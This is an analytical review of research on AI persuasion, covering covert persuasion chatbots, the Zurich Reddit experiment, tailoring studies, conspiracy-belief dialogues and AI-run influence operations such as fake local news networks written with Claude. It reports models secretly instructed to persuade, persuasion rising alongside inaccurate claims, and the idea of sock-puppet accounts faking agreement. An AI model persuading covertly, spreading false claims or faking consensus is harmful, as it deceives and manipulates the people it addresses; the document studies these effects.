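*Outer Limits* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites the Zurich experiment as a reason to keep experimental content off the platform. The team built a browser extension that changes the posts and comments on a volunteer's own screen while the rest of the Reddit page loads as usual. It also intercepts the volunteer's votes and replies, so nothing reaches the forum. In a test with 219 people, volunteers who saw altered posts were not significantly more likely to find them odd than those who saw real ones. A study of this kind could compare generic and community-aligned replies written by the same model and measure persuasion with an opinion survey instead of deltas. But its volunteers would be reading about someone else's opinion and would have less at stake than a person who had posted their own.

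The closest thing to a later field test suggests that the Zurich success rates would not carry over to people who haven't asked for a debate. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. They knew they were talking to an AI, but not that it was trying to persuade them.

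The secret persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, around ten times as much. One reason for the difference was that the secret persuader had few opportunities to argue. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the persuasive version had seen basic income mentioned, and the share reached 60% only after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. The Zurich accounts didn't have this problem, because everyone they replied to had chosen the subject and invited strangers to argue about it.

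## How much does knowing the listener add to AI persuasion?

Giving language models personal information about the listener made them only 0.43 percentage points more persuasive in the largest experiment on this question. Conversations with the models moved opinion by about 9.4 points on average, so the information accounted for roughly a twentieth of the effect. Smaller experiments have reported much larger gains, or none. Their results seem to conflict mainly because researchers compared tailored messages with different alternatives and most of the experiments were too small to detect a gain of half a point.

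### Do people prefer messages that match them?

A model needs very little information to write a message that suits a type of person. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) used prompts as simple as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". In seven experiments, 1,788 people answered questions about their personality, values or politics and judged advertisements, health messages and appeals for action on climate change. Of 33 tests of whether tailoring helped, 30 pointed in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Tailoring to extraversion or openness worked fairly consistently, while tailoring to agreeableness had no detectable effect. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that AI had written the advertisements to suit different personalities, and the effects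 of tailoring largely persisted.

The pattern was weaker for political advertisements. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports four experiments, one with 440 British participants and three with about 800, in which each person rated ten advertisements from 1 to 5. Two experiments used real Facebook advertisements, and the other two used versions that GPT-3 or ChatGPT had rewritten for people high or low in openness. People generally found an advertisement more persuasive when its openness score was close to their own. But the effect was less than half as large for ChatGPT's versions as for the real advertisements, and for GPT-3's versions it was small enough to be due to chance.

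The researchers argue that even small effects matter because fractions of a percentage point can decide elections. They estimate that matching would persuade an extra 2,490 of every 100,000 people. But they count people as persuaded if they rate the advertisement above the midpoint of the scale, and someone can find an advertisement persuasive without changing their opinion or their vote.

In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write one-line phone advertisements for people high in openness and for people high in neuroticism, a tendency to worry. In their experiment with 400 people, readers high in openness rated the AI's openness advertisement 4.14 out of 5, while other readers rated it 3.71. The neuroticism advertisement did no better among neurotic readers than among others. But these comparisons are between different people reading the same advertisement,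 and people who enjoy new experiences may simply like advertisements for new phones.

As Matz and colleagues acknowledge, most experiments of this kind also lack a generic message for comparison.

### Does tailoring beat a generic message?

The table below lists six studies that made this comparison. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, staged short debates, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, studied longer conversations. The other four tested tailoring in single messages.

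| Study | People | What the model knew | Outcome | Tailored against generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, final experiment | 297 | Each person's most pronounced personality trait | Ratings and the price people would pay | Better for a trip to Rome, no clear difference for trainers |
| *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, first study | 658 | Age group, gender, politics, religiosity | Share of a 10-cent bonus given to each charity | No clear difference |
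| The same, second study | 642 | The same | The same | 13.7% against 11.1% |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | 8,587 | One to nine facts, mostly demographic | Support for a policy | 1.37 points worse, possibly by chance |
| *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* | 1,862 and 1,819 | Answers to a survey | Opinion on a policy | No clear difference |
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | Six demographic facts | Agreement after a debate | 48.7% higher odds, possibly by chance |
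| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | The person's opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine other facts | Agreement after a conversation | 0.43 points better |

The clearest gain for single messages came from an advertisement for a weekend in Rome. Matz and colleagues knew their participants' personalities from questionnaires completed at least six months earlier. ChatGPT wrote each person an advertisement that suited their most pronounced trait, and each person also rated a generic one. Based on the first advertisement each person saw, tailoring made people willing to pay $117 more for the trip. The difference was $58 when each person's answers to both advertisements were compared. For Nike trainers the differences were $5 and $2, and either could be chance. The researchers suggest that a trip leaves more room for tailoring, since an advertisement can offer nightlife to an extravert and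 a weekend without schedules to someone who dislikes planning.

The donation appeals are weaker evidence for tailoring than the 13.7% suggests. That figure averages results for appeals by people and by GPT-4.5. The second study changed only the readers and the human-written appeals, and reused GPT-4.5's appeals from the first study, where tailoring brought no clear gain. In the second study, readers rated GPT-4.5's correctly personalized appeals 4.93 out of 7 for persuasiveness and its generic ones 4.94. Appeals aimed at the wrong kind of reader scored lower, at 4.55, but still received 11.0% of the bonus on average, almost the same as generic ones.

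Hackenburg and Margetts found no clear evidence that giving GPT-4 more facts about a reader made its messages more persuasive. Each additional fact went with an extra 0.13 points of persuasion, which could easily be chance, and no kind of fact worked better than the others. On digital privacy, tailored messages seemed to do better than generic ones, moving opinion by 8.02 points compared with 6.37. But messages tailored to the wrong attributes moved opinion by 8.03 points, so a good fit with the reader can't explain the difference. On sanctions against China, tailored messages moved opinion by 7.29 points and generic ones by 11.94, a gap too large to put down to chance.

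*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports two experiments in which GPT-4 tried to change Americans' opinions, one about immigration and the other about teachers' political views in the classroom. Its messages moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points, whether or not it had tailored them. When GPT-4o summarized each message's main argument in a sentence, the summaries for tailored and generic messages overlapped heavily, though the full texts differed in style. This similarity let the researchers study customization without also changing the quality of the arguments. But it means the experiments mostly tested whether people respond better to a personalized version of the same reasons. They provide less evidence about what happens when a model finds a reason that matters to one person and not to another.

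### What did the GPT-4 debates show?

In the study by Salvi and colleagues, participants spent about ten minutes debating either GPT-4 or another participant on a proposition, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms. The researchers randomly assigned each person a side. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

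The main result was that people who debated GPT-4 with access to their personal data had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent after the debate than people who debated a human without it. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Leaving out ties, this means GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than the human 64.4% of the time (1.812 ÷ 2.812), not that 81.2% more people changed their minds.

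But this compares an AI that had personal data with a human who had none. The effect of the data is the difference between GPT-4 with it and GPT-4 without it, each of which debated 150 people. The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant, but in September 2026 Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) said in *Author Correction* that this was a calculation error. Giving GPT-4 personal data raised the odds by 48.7%, but the 95% interval runs from 2.9% lower odds to 127.6% higher. By the same arithmetic as before, GPT-4 with personal data would be more persuasive than GPT-4 without it about 60% of the time, with a 95% interval of 49% to 69%.

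The corrected result still leans towards a gain from personalization, and a larger experiment might confirm one. But Salvi and colleagues now advise caution about attributing GPT-4's whole advantage to personalization, because the model may be persuasive in general. Earlier papers cited the original result with more confidence. For example, Meguellati and colleagues said it highlighted "the potency of personalization in dialogue".

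Human debaters who received the six facts did no better than those who did not. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, people tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue, so some of GPT-4's apparent advantage may come from avoiding this shift. Personal data barely changed the measured style of GPT-4's writing, including its length, tone and use of pronouns. If the data helped, they probably did so by changing GPT-4's choice of arguments, which these measures would not detect.

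There is not yet enough evidence on tailoring to calculate a useful average effect. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no average difference between AI and human persuaders. Only one of the seven studies, the debates with GPT-4, gave the model personal data, so the average can't show what tailoring adds.

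### The largest test

Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models argue with British adults about 707 political issues between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements about an issue, explained their opinion in writing, talked to a model and then rated the statements again. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

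The researchers tried three ways of using personal information. In the first experiment, they added the person's starting opinion and written explanation to the model's prompt. In the second, they fine-tuned models on earlier conversations, about half of which came with this information and nine other facts, such as the person's age, party and trust in AI. In the second and third experiments, they also gave the same information to a judge model that chose between possible replies. Using personal information added 0.43 points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

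The gain is unlikely to be chance, but it was smaller than the gains from most of the other changes that the researchers examined.

| Change | Extra persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Information about the person | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power used in training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to supply facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| A judge to choose each reply (open models) | 2.32 |
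| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.94 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message from it | 3.60 |

The figure for computing power is less certain than the results of random assignment because it comes from comparing models of different sizes. Conversation made GPT-4o 41% more persuasive and GPT-4.5 52% more persuasive. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

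The researchers also randomly assigned each conversation one of eight sets of instructions on how to persuade. Models given a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 points, while those told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.60 points, or 27% more. Moral reframing did significantly worse than the basic instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the listener's own views. Both strategies depend heavily on knowing the listener, and they may have done worse because the models often had to guess people's values or spend some of a short conversation asking about them.

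The researchers trained the judge, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and the judge picked one. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The judge helped commercial models less, adding 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their replies varied less. Fine-tuning open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no detectable effect. Training on successful comments didn't seem to help in the Reddit experiment either.

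### Persuasion and accuracy

Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also led them to make more factual claims. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasion between their experimental conditions. The link between claims and persuasion is a correlation, and instructions that produce more claims may also improve arguments in other ways.

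The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims. Its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When told to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. Overall, it was about 12.5 points less accurate than the August 2024 version, which was less persuasive. Adding the judge to open models reduced their accuracy by 2.2 points.

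The false claims don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models may make false claims because they pack so many facts into a conversation that they run out of true ones that help their case.

In the 500 conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, the models moved opinion by 15.9 points. They made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition. Among people who initially disagreed with the model, the most persuasive conditions moved opinion by 26.5 points. A persuader trying to reproduce these results would gain more from having many facts to present than from having information about the listener, but the listener would need to check those facts.

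### Why do the results differ?

Some of the apparent disagreement is only imprecision. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, an experiment needs roughly

*people in each group = 16 × (standard deviation of answers ÷ difference)²*

If answers have a standard deviation of 12 points after researchers allow for each person's starting opinion, an experiment would need about 580 people in each group to detect a difference of 2 points, but about 12,500 to detect one of 0.43. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* used experiments designed to detect differences of 2 points or more. The average difference that Hackenburg and Margetts reported has a 95% interval of roughly −3.6 to +0.8 points. A true average gain of 0.43 points would therefore be consistent with both studies, although neither found one.

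Another reason is that generic messages vary in quality. For the generic ad, Matz and colleagues asked ChatGPT only for "a short ad for a weekend getaway to Rome". Asking for a tailored version gave ChatGPT a particular reader to write for, which may have made its writing livelier in general. Hackenburg and Margetts's generic message was much harder for a tailored one to beat. They told GPT-4 that it was an expert in political persuasion and should choose its arguments, tone and style strategically, whether or not it knew anything about the reader.

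In a 200-word message, tailoring may also take up space that the model could have used for a better general argument. And generic messages are likely to improve as models do. In a second experiment, Meguellati and colleagues used newer models to make untailored advertisements based on general principles such as expert authority. People preferred these to human-made advertisements 59% of the time. The AI-generated images account for part of this preference, and the experiment didn't compare the advertisements with tailored ones.

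Researchers also disagree about which personal data a fair test should use. In a published letter, Teeny and Matz argued that Hackenburg and Margetts should have expected to find no effect from personalization, because they used simple demographic facts instead of psychological traits. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answered that party, race, age and gender strongly influence political attitudes, and that campaigns can actually obtain these facts. They agreed that GPT-4 may not have tailored its messages enough, and stressed that they had not concluded personalization can't work.

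A personality score may be a better guide than age to which holiday someone would enjoy, but few campaigns can give voters a personality test first. Even with good data, a model has to work out what they imply. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what particular groups believe, or reduced each group to its most typical opinion. Matz and colleagues had planned to use people's whole personality profiles, but ChatGPT tended to write one sentence for each trait. Better data alone may not solve the problem, since the models in the largest test had people's own explanations of their opinions and still gained less than half a point.

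Studies also tend to find larger effects on people's ratings of a message than on their behaviour or opinions. In one experiment by Matz and colleagues, 320 people each saw only one version of a phone advertisement and one of a climate speech. People rated the versions that suited them as more effective, but the effects on how much they would pay or donate were small and could have been due to chance. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* defends the use of ratings by citing a review that found a correlation of 0.41 between how persuasive people say a message is and their attitudes or intentions. However, a correlation of that size means that ratings account for only about 17% of the variation in those outcomes (0.41² ≈ 0.17).

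Finally, a conversation can reveal much of what a persuader would otherwise need to know in advance. Even without personal data, the models in the largest test could read what each person wrote over several turns. Someone who opposes a policy because of its cost will probably say so by the second turn, and the model can then answer that objection. The 0.43 points therefore measure the value of having personal data before the conversation starts, not the value of adapting to a person in general. Part of the advantage of conversation over a single message may come from adapting to replies, but conversations also give a model room for more facts, and the experiment did not separate the two.

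All of these tailoring tests used models released by spring 2025. Newer models may be better at working out which reasons suit a person, but they may also write stronger generic messages, so it is hard to predict whether the gain from tailoring will grow.

### Individuals and communities

Almost all of this research tests messages tailored to individuals. The donation appeals come closest to tailoring for groups, but their 24 groups were demographic categories, such as older, religious, right-leaning men, whose members don't share a forum, a set of rules or a way of arguing. None of the six studies gave a model a community's rules or past conversations. The Reddit experiment came closer to tailoring for a community, but it can't isolate the effect of the forum's style.

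Survey experiments also leave out the stage where knowing a community probably matters most, which is getting the message read, because researchers pay participants to read whatever they are shown. Everyone on a survey panel would read the Station Road resident's generic argument, but in the local-history group the same post might break a rule against campaigning and reach no one. Knowing that rule could help her more than any fact about an individual reader, and the experiments on personalization would not detect that benefit.

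## How do the topic and the course of the conversation change the result?

In 2024, conversations with AI shifted American voters' preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump by about 3 points on a 100-point scale, while similar conversations shifted Massachusetts voters' support for legalizing psychedelic drugs by about 23 points (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*). The difference between the two topics is far larger than the 0.43 points added by giving models information about the listener in the largest test of personalization.

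### Candidates and a ballot measure

Participants exchanged messages with a model that argued for one side of a real contest. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the American election experiment had three rounds, and that the model was told to stay respectful and factual and to fit its arguments to the person's stated preferences. The table shows how far apart people ended up after talking to models on opposite sides, adjusted for where they started.

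| Contest | Gap between the two sides (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| American presidential election, 2024 | 2.9 | 2.0–3.7 |
| Polish presidential election, 2025 | 9.9 | 6.7–13.2 |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | 10.0 | 7.5–12.6 |
| Massachusetts measure on psychedelics, 2024 | 22.7 | 17.0–28.5 |

Each gap combines the effects of two models arguing for opposite sides, so on average each model moved people by about half the gap. In the American election, each model had the most effect on people who opposed its candidate, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Among people who already supported a candidate, those who talked to that candidate's model were about 2 points more likely to say they would vote than those who talked to the opposing model.

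The American experiment also varied whether the model discussed the candidates' policies or their personalities. Assuming the conversations were split evenly between the two, the published estimates imply a gap of about 3.8 points for policy and 1.9 for personality. The 95% interval for the difference between these gaps runs from 0.1 to 3.6 points, so policy's advantage may be tiny. The focus had no detectable effect on which candidate people said they would vote for.

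Facts mattered more than personalization. When Lin and colleagues told the models to avoid facts and evidence, the gap fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Removing personalization in Poland reduced the gap by only 1.6 points, which could be due to chance. Vargiu and Nai note that most of the models' claims were accurate, but models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in every country.

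### Why do unfamiliar topics leave more room?

Someone who has thought little about an issue has few reasons for their opinion, so a handful of new ones can change it a lot. A simple model treats an opinion as the average of all the reasons a person knows, each placed on a scale from 0 (against) to 100 (for). If someone knows n reasons and hears k new ones, then

*shift in opinion = k ÷ (n + k) × (average of the new reasons − starting opinion)*

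Suppose two people start at 50 and each hears five new reasons that all point to 100. The one who already knew five reasons moves 25 points, while the one who already knew 95 moves 2.5.

Real people do not weigh every reason equally, and party loyalty can outweigh all the others. But the model helps explain why a presidential race is hard to shift. Voters have already heard a lot about the candidates, so much of what a chatbot can tell them isn't new. Support already near 100 also cannot rise far.

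The Massachusetts results mostly fit. The conversations also moved voters' opinions on legalizing drugs in general by 9 points. They moved opinions on cannabis, which the state had legalized in 2016, by less than 3 points, and that could be chance. But the conversations were about psychedelics, so there was less reason for opinions on cannabis to change.

The comparison between contests is less clear because the 22.7-point gap covers only the 193 voters who did not start with strong views. Strong opponents of the measure still moved 15 points towards it, compared with opponents in a control group, while strong supporters moved less than 6 points away.

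Canada and Poland also had elections between candidates, but the gaps there were more than three times as large as the American one. Mark Carney had only just entered electoral politics and Karol Nawrocki had never held elected office, so voters may have had more to learn. But the conversations also differed in topic. Those in Canada and Poland covered the policy issue each participant had called most important, while some of the American ones were about personality. Familiarity with the candidates is a reasonable but unproven explanation for part of the pattern.

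### What can a model do with a reply?

A model can adjust to the course of a conversation because the program that runs it normally gives it the earlier messages before each reply. If a shopkeeper on Station Road tells a chatbot that her customers will have nowhere to park, it can reply that 70 of the 90 spaces will stay. If she says that the spaces outside her own shop are the ones going, it can concede the point and mention the review after a year. If she says only that the plan is stupid, it can ask what worries her most. If figures don't interest her, it can switch to describing what the street would be like to walk along.

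Conceding a true objection does little harm to the model's case, and it keeps the model from using its next message to argue a point it can't win. Asking questions has a larger drawback. It can uncover the objection that matters, but it takes up a turn that could have been used to present evidence, as may have happened with deep canvassing.

### Rebutting a person's own evidence

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) designed the experiment in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* around answering what a person had just said. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100.

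The model then received each person's evidence and rating, with instructions to argue them out of the belief. Over three rounds, lasting about eight minutes on average, it rebutted that evidence and whatever the person said next. A control group talked to the same model about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Participants in both groups knew they were talking to an AI.

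In the first study, belief fell 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group. In the second, it fell 12.3 points more. In the first study, 27% of the people who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Participants' belief had not changed significantly since the conversation when they were contacted ten days and two months later. Even if everyone who dropped out had returned to their original belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points.

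A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims by the model as true and the other as misleading. In the few cases where someone named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme, belief did not fall significantly. Belief in conspiracy theories that weren't discussed fell by about 3 points. But *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that such conversations leave no lasting improvement in people's general ability to spot falsehoods.

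The participants were Americans who took surveys for money and had agreed to keep talking. Costello and colleagues say it is not yet known whether the method would work on people active in conspiracy groups. Among participants who called the theory extremely important to their worldview, the effect was about 6 points.

### Facts or rapport?

A chatbot is also patient and polite, so people might have changed their minds because they felt heard. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested this by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The table shows how far belief fell in its first study, which had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4.

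| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The model has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| Researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Researchers warn people that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The model has instructions to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

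Only the ban on facts made a clear difference. The other versions may still have differed, because the study could easily have missed differences smaller than 6 or 7 points. Some of the 3.8-point fall may be ordinary drift, since belief fell by 1.4 points in a second study among people who had chatted about something else. An earlier version of the paper described the result without facts as no effect.

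Without the facts, the model told many more stories and appealed more to empathy. The experiment is therefore good evidence that stories and empathy cannot replace facts, but weaker evidence that rapport adds nothing when the model also uses facts.

Warmth alone may even be unhelpful. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), making a chatbot warmer reduced its persuasive effect, and so did fitting its answers to the user's context, although doing both reduced it less than the separate effects would suggest. Both changes also altered the length and readability of the answers, which could explain the results. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that conversations with an AI still reduced belief in conspiracies when people thought the AI was human.

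The second study in *Just the Facts* used GPT-5.2 and gave some participants a single message instead of a conversation. The message had about 79% of the conversation's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%, so the later turns added a modest amount or nothing. Earlier experiments on political issues disagree about how much conversation adds. In this study, the single message already answered the evidence each participant had written down. Costello and colleagues did not test a generic rebuttal of the same theory, so they can't tell how much of the effect came from tailoring.

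If AI persuasion depends mostly on facts, it should work less well when few facts are available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested conversations immediately after the July 2024 attempt on Trump's life and the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. In an earlier version of that paper, which covered only the attempt on Trump, the effect was 0.38 standard deviations, compared with 1.15 and 0.79 in the two studies from 2024. The effect was smaller even though the theories were new and unfamiliar, which should have made them easy to dislodge.

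Part of that difference may arise because some people in the comparison group read a fact sheet about the attack. The public also knew almost nothing about the gunman or his motives, so the model had few facts to present. By contrast, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that conversations reduced belief in theories that have circulated for centuries. The age of a belief seems to matter less than whether the model has relevant facts that the believer has not already dismissed.

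People's reports of the counterarguments they had heard before give this idea mixed support. In *Just the Facts*, people who said they had heard many counterarguments changed their minds about as much as people who said they had heard few. But those who thought the earlier counterarguments were weak changed their minds less.

Facts may also change people's opinions more than their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of model and type of conversation. Combinations from which people said they learned more also tended to change their attitudes more, with a correlation of 0.87 for support for a petition. But a combination's effect on attitudes did not predict its effect on what people did.

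### Persuasion that nobody asked for

Models also use persuasive techniques when people only want advice. *Spontaneous Persuasion* simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, starting from 40 popular posts in four Reddit forums. A separately prompted model played the user in one of 15 styles, such as venting, arguing or asking for facts. In half of the conversations, the model being tested was not told to persuade. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models, then labelled each reply with techniques from a list of 40.

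All but three of the 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasion technique, but the list of techniques includes appeals to logic, so any reply that gave a reason for its advice could count. The differences between topics are more useful for understanding how models adapt. Appeals to logic appeared in 82% of replies on a forum for simple explanations and 76% on a politics forum. Encouragement appeared in 53% of replies on a mental health forum, compared with 20% overall.

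The user's style made much less difference. Models complimented the user more when the user told a personal story and offered more evidence when the user asked for facts, but otherwise the mix of techniques barely changed. A model could still answer each objection with different content while using the same techniques. When prompted to be persuasive, models relied even more on logic and invited the user to reflect in under 4% of replies, down from about 21%.

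The study also labelled 372 of people's popular comments under the same posts. Of these, 23% appealed to logic, compared with 69% of the models' replies. People appealed more to negative emotions and to the experience of ordinary people. By default, then, models argue differently from the people whose comments these communities upvote, though some of the difference may be due to the length of the comments and replies. Because the users were simulated, the study shows which techniques models use but not whether those techniques change anyone's mind.

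### When in a conversation does persuasion happen?

In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) looked for the turn in a conversation at which persuasion succeeds or fails. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. To train the probes, they ran about 100 successful and 100 unsuccessful dialogues, written by GPT-4o, through a small Llama model.

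They then applied the probes to two other collections of conversations. In one, pairs of people talked for about 20 turns while one urged the other to give to charity. In the other, GPT models had written both sides, usually in about 10 turns. The probe best distinguished successful from failed persuasion between turns 8 and 12 in the human conversations, and in the last turn or two in the AI-written ones.

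This shows when the outcome becomes detectable in the text, which may be later than when the listener decides. People in the charity conversations usually announced their decision around the middle and then chatted or said goodbye. The AI-written listeners tended to stay sceptical until the end, which may only reflect how models write persuasion scenes. The probe also scored politeness as agreement. In one failed attempt, its estimate of success dropped when the listener refused to donate, then rose when the conversation closed with good wishes.

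None of the conversations involved an AI persuading a real person, but a similar tool could run during a live conversation and detect when an argument had failed, so that an AI persuader could try another or stop.

Body signals could give the persuader such feedback before the listener replies. In the virtual-reality experiment by Wei and colleagues, a headset measured heart rate and pupil size from the moment the chatbot's message appeared until the person answered. Before the main experiment, the team checked whether the measurements changed what the model wrote. Judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion in nearly all replies when the model had both the measurements and an instruction to use them, compared with 15% with the instruction alone and 3% with the measurements alone.

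In the main experiment, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without it. The sensing chatbot had slightly shorter conversations, and about 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% of the ordinary chatbot's. The sensing chatbot may have been more persuasive because it made more assertions, not because it read people's feelings correctly.

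Wei and colleagues did not test whether the model guessed emotions accurately. They could have given it another person's heartbeat, with the same instructions, as the equivalent of a mismatched message. Even after learning about the sensing, one participant said of the signals, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

### From a private chat to a public thread

The experiments on elections, conspiracy theories and body signals all tested private exchanges between one person and one chatbot. The researchers paid or otherwise recruited people to stay. Nature Asia (2025) reports that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. In a forum, by contrast, a poster can leave after one reply, and other members can point out errors the poster would have missed.

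People other than the poster also read a public reply. If it moved the poster by 12 points and each of 300 silent readers by 0.2, the readers' combined change would be 60 points, five times the poster's. Costello and colleagues suggested in 2024 that AI accounts could reply to conspiracy claims on social media to benefit observers as well as posters, but their experiments included no observers.

A reply that works in private may not suit those readers. If a particular video convinced someone that an election was stolen, a model can persuade him by explaining that video. Readers who have never seen it, and who believe the theory for other reasons, would learn little from the explanation. On Station Road, an answer about the spaces outside one shop may be irrelevant to the owner of another. The poster may also find it harder to concede in front of people who agreed with the original post.

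Votes affect who sees a reply and also show readers what other people think of it. A private experiment cannot measure how much a score of minus 12, for example, would put readers off.

The reactions of other listeners can change the result even when the argument stays the same. Sasaki (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, added a second AI to a text conversation as another listener. People changed their attitudes more when this listener accepted the argument than when it remained unpersuaded, and their own acceptance rose at the moment it was persuaded. A three-way chat is much simpler than a forum, but the experiment suggests that a persuader with several accounts could persuade more people by having one account pretend to be convinced.

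## How do real influence campaigns adapt to their audiences?

Influence operations already use language models to tailor their messages to particular countries, constituencies and people. Most of the operations that AI companies have exposed reached few real readers, and no one measured whether opinions changed in any of the cases below.

### What is an AI swarm?

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adjust in real time to how people and platforms react, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms. The researchers expect swarms to find receptive communities and tailor their messages to each one's beliefs and cultural cues. A swarm could also test many versions of a message and spread the ones that do best.

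One danger they describe is false consensus. People judge a claim partly by how many others seem to believe it, which makes sense only if those others formed their opinions separately. If n opinions have an average correlation of r with each other, they carry about as much information as

*n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

independent ones. Suppose twenty people comment in favour of the Station Road cycle lane. If they have all read the same local paper and r is 0.1, their comments are worth about seven independent opinions. If one operator writes all twenty, r is 1 and they are worth one. Tailoring hides this, because each account can give a different reason in a different voice.

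Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend partly on how companies design and run their platforms. They also acknowledge that the covert Twitter operation Russia's Internet Research Agency ran in 2016 seems to have achieved little. 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think the example shows the limits of human labour, which is slow and expensive, and they expect AI to help remove those limits.

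How much AI will help such campaigns depends largely on why the Russian operation achieved little. If its staff could not write enough or adapt quickly enough, AI should make such campaigns far more effective. AI will help much less if the reason was that few people pay attention to strangers' posts or trust them.

### One story, opposite politics

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic's first threat report had described a single commercial network that sold influence to clients. In two of the new cases, an advertising or marketing firm ran the operation alongside its ordinary work. This fits a January 2023 prediction, cited in Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, that generative AI would bring more actors into influence operations and increase outsourcing.

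Anthropic traced one network to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The network ran about 70 news sites that posed as independent local newsrooms, each with a matching account on X. More than 250 other fake accounts commented on and shared the articles. Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch and rewrote others from genuine reporting, under the names of invented journalists.

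The rewriting was a crude form of community alignment. The operators had Claude slant the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences, and add a political angle to stories that had none. On 11 September 2025, several of the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for each region.

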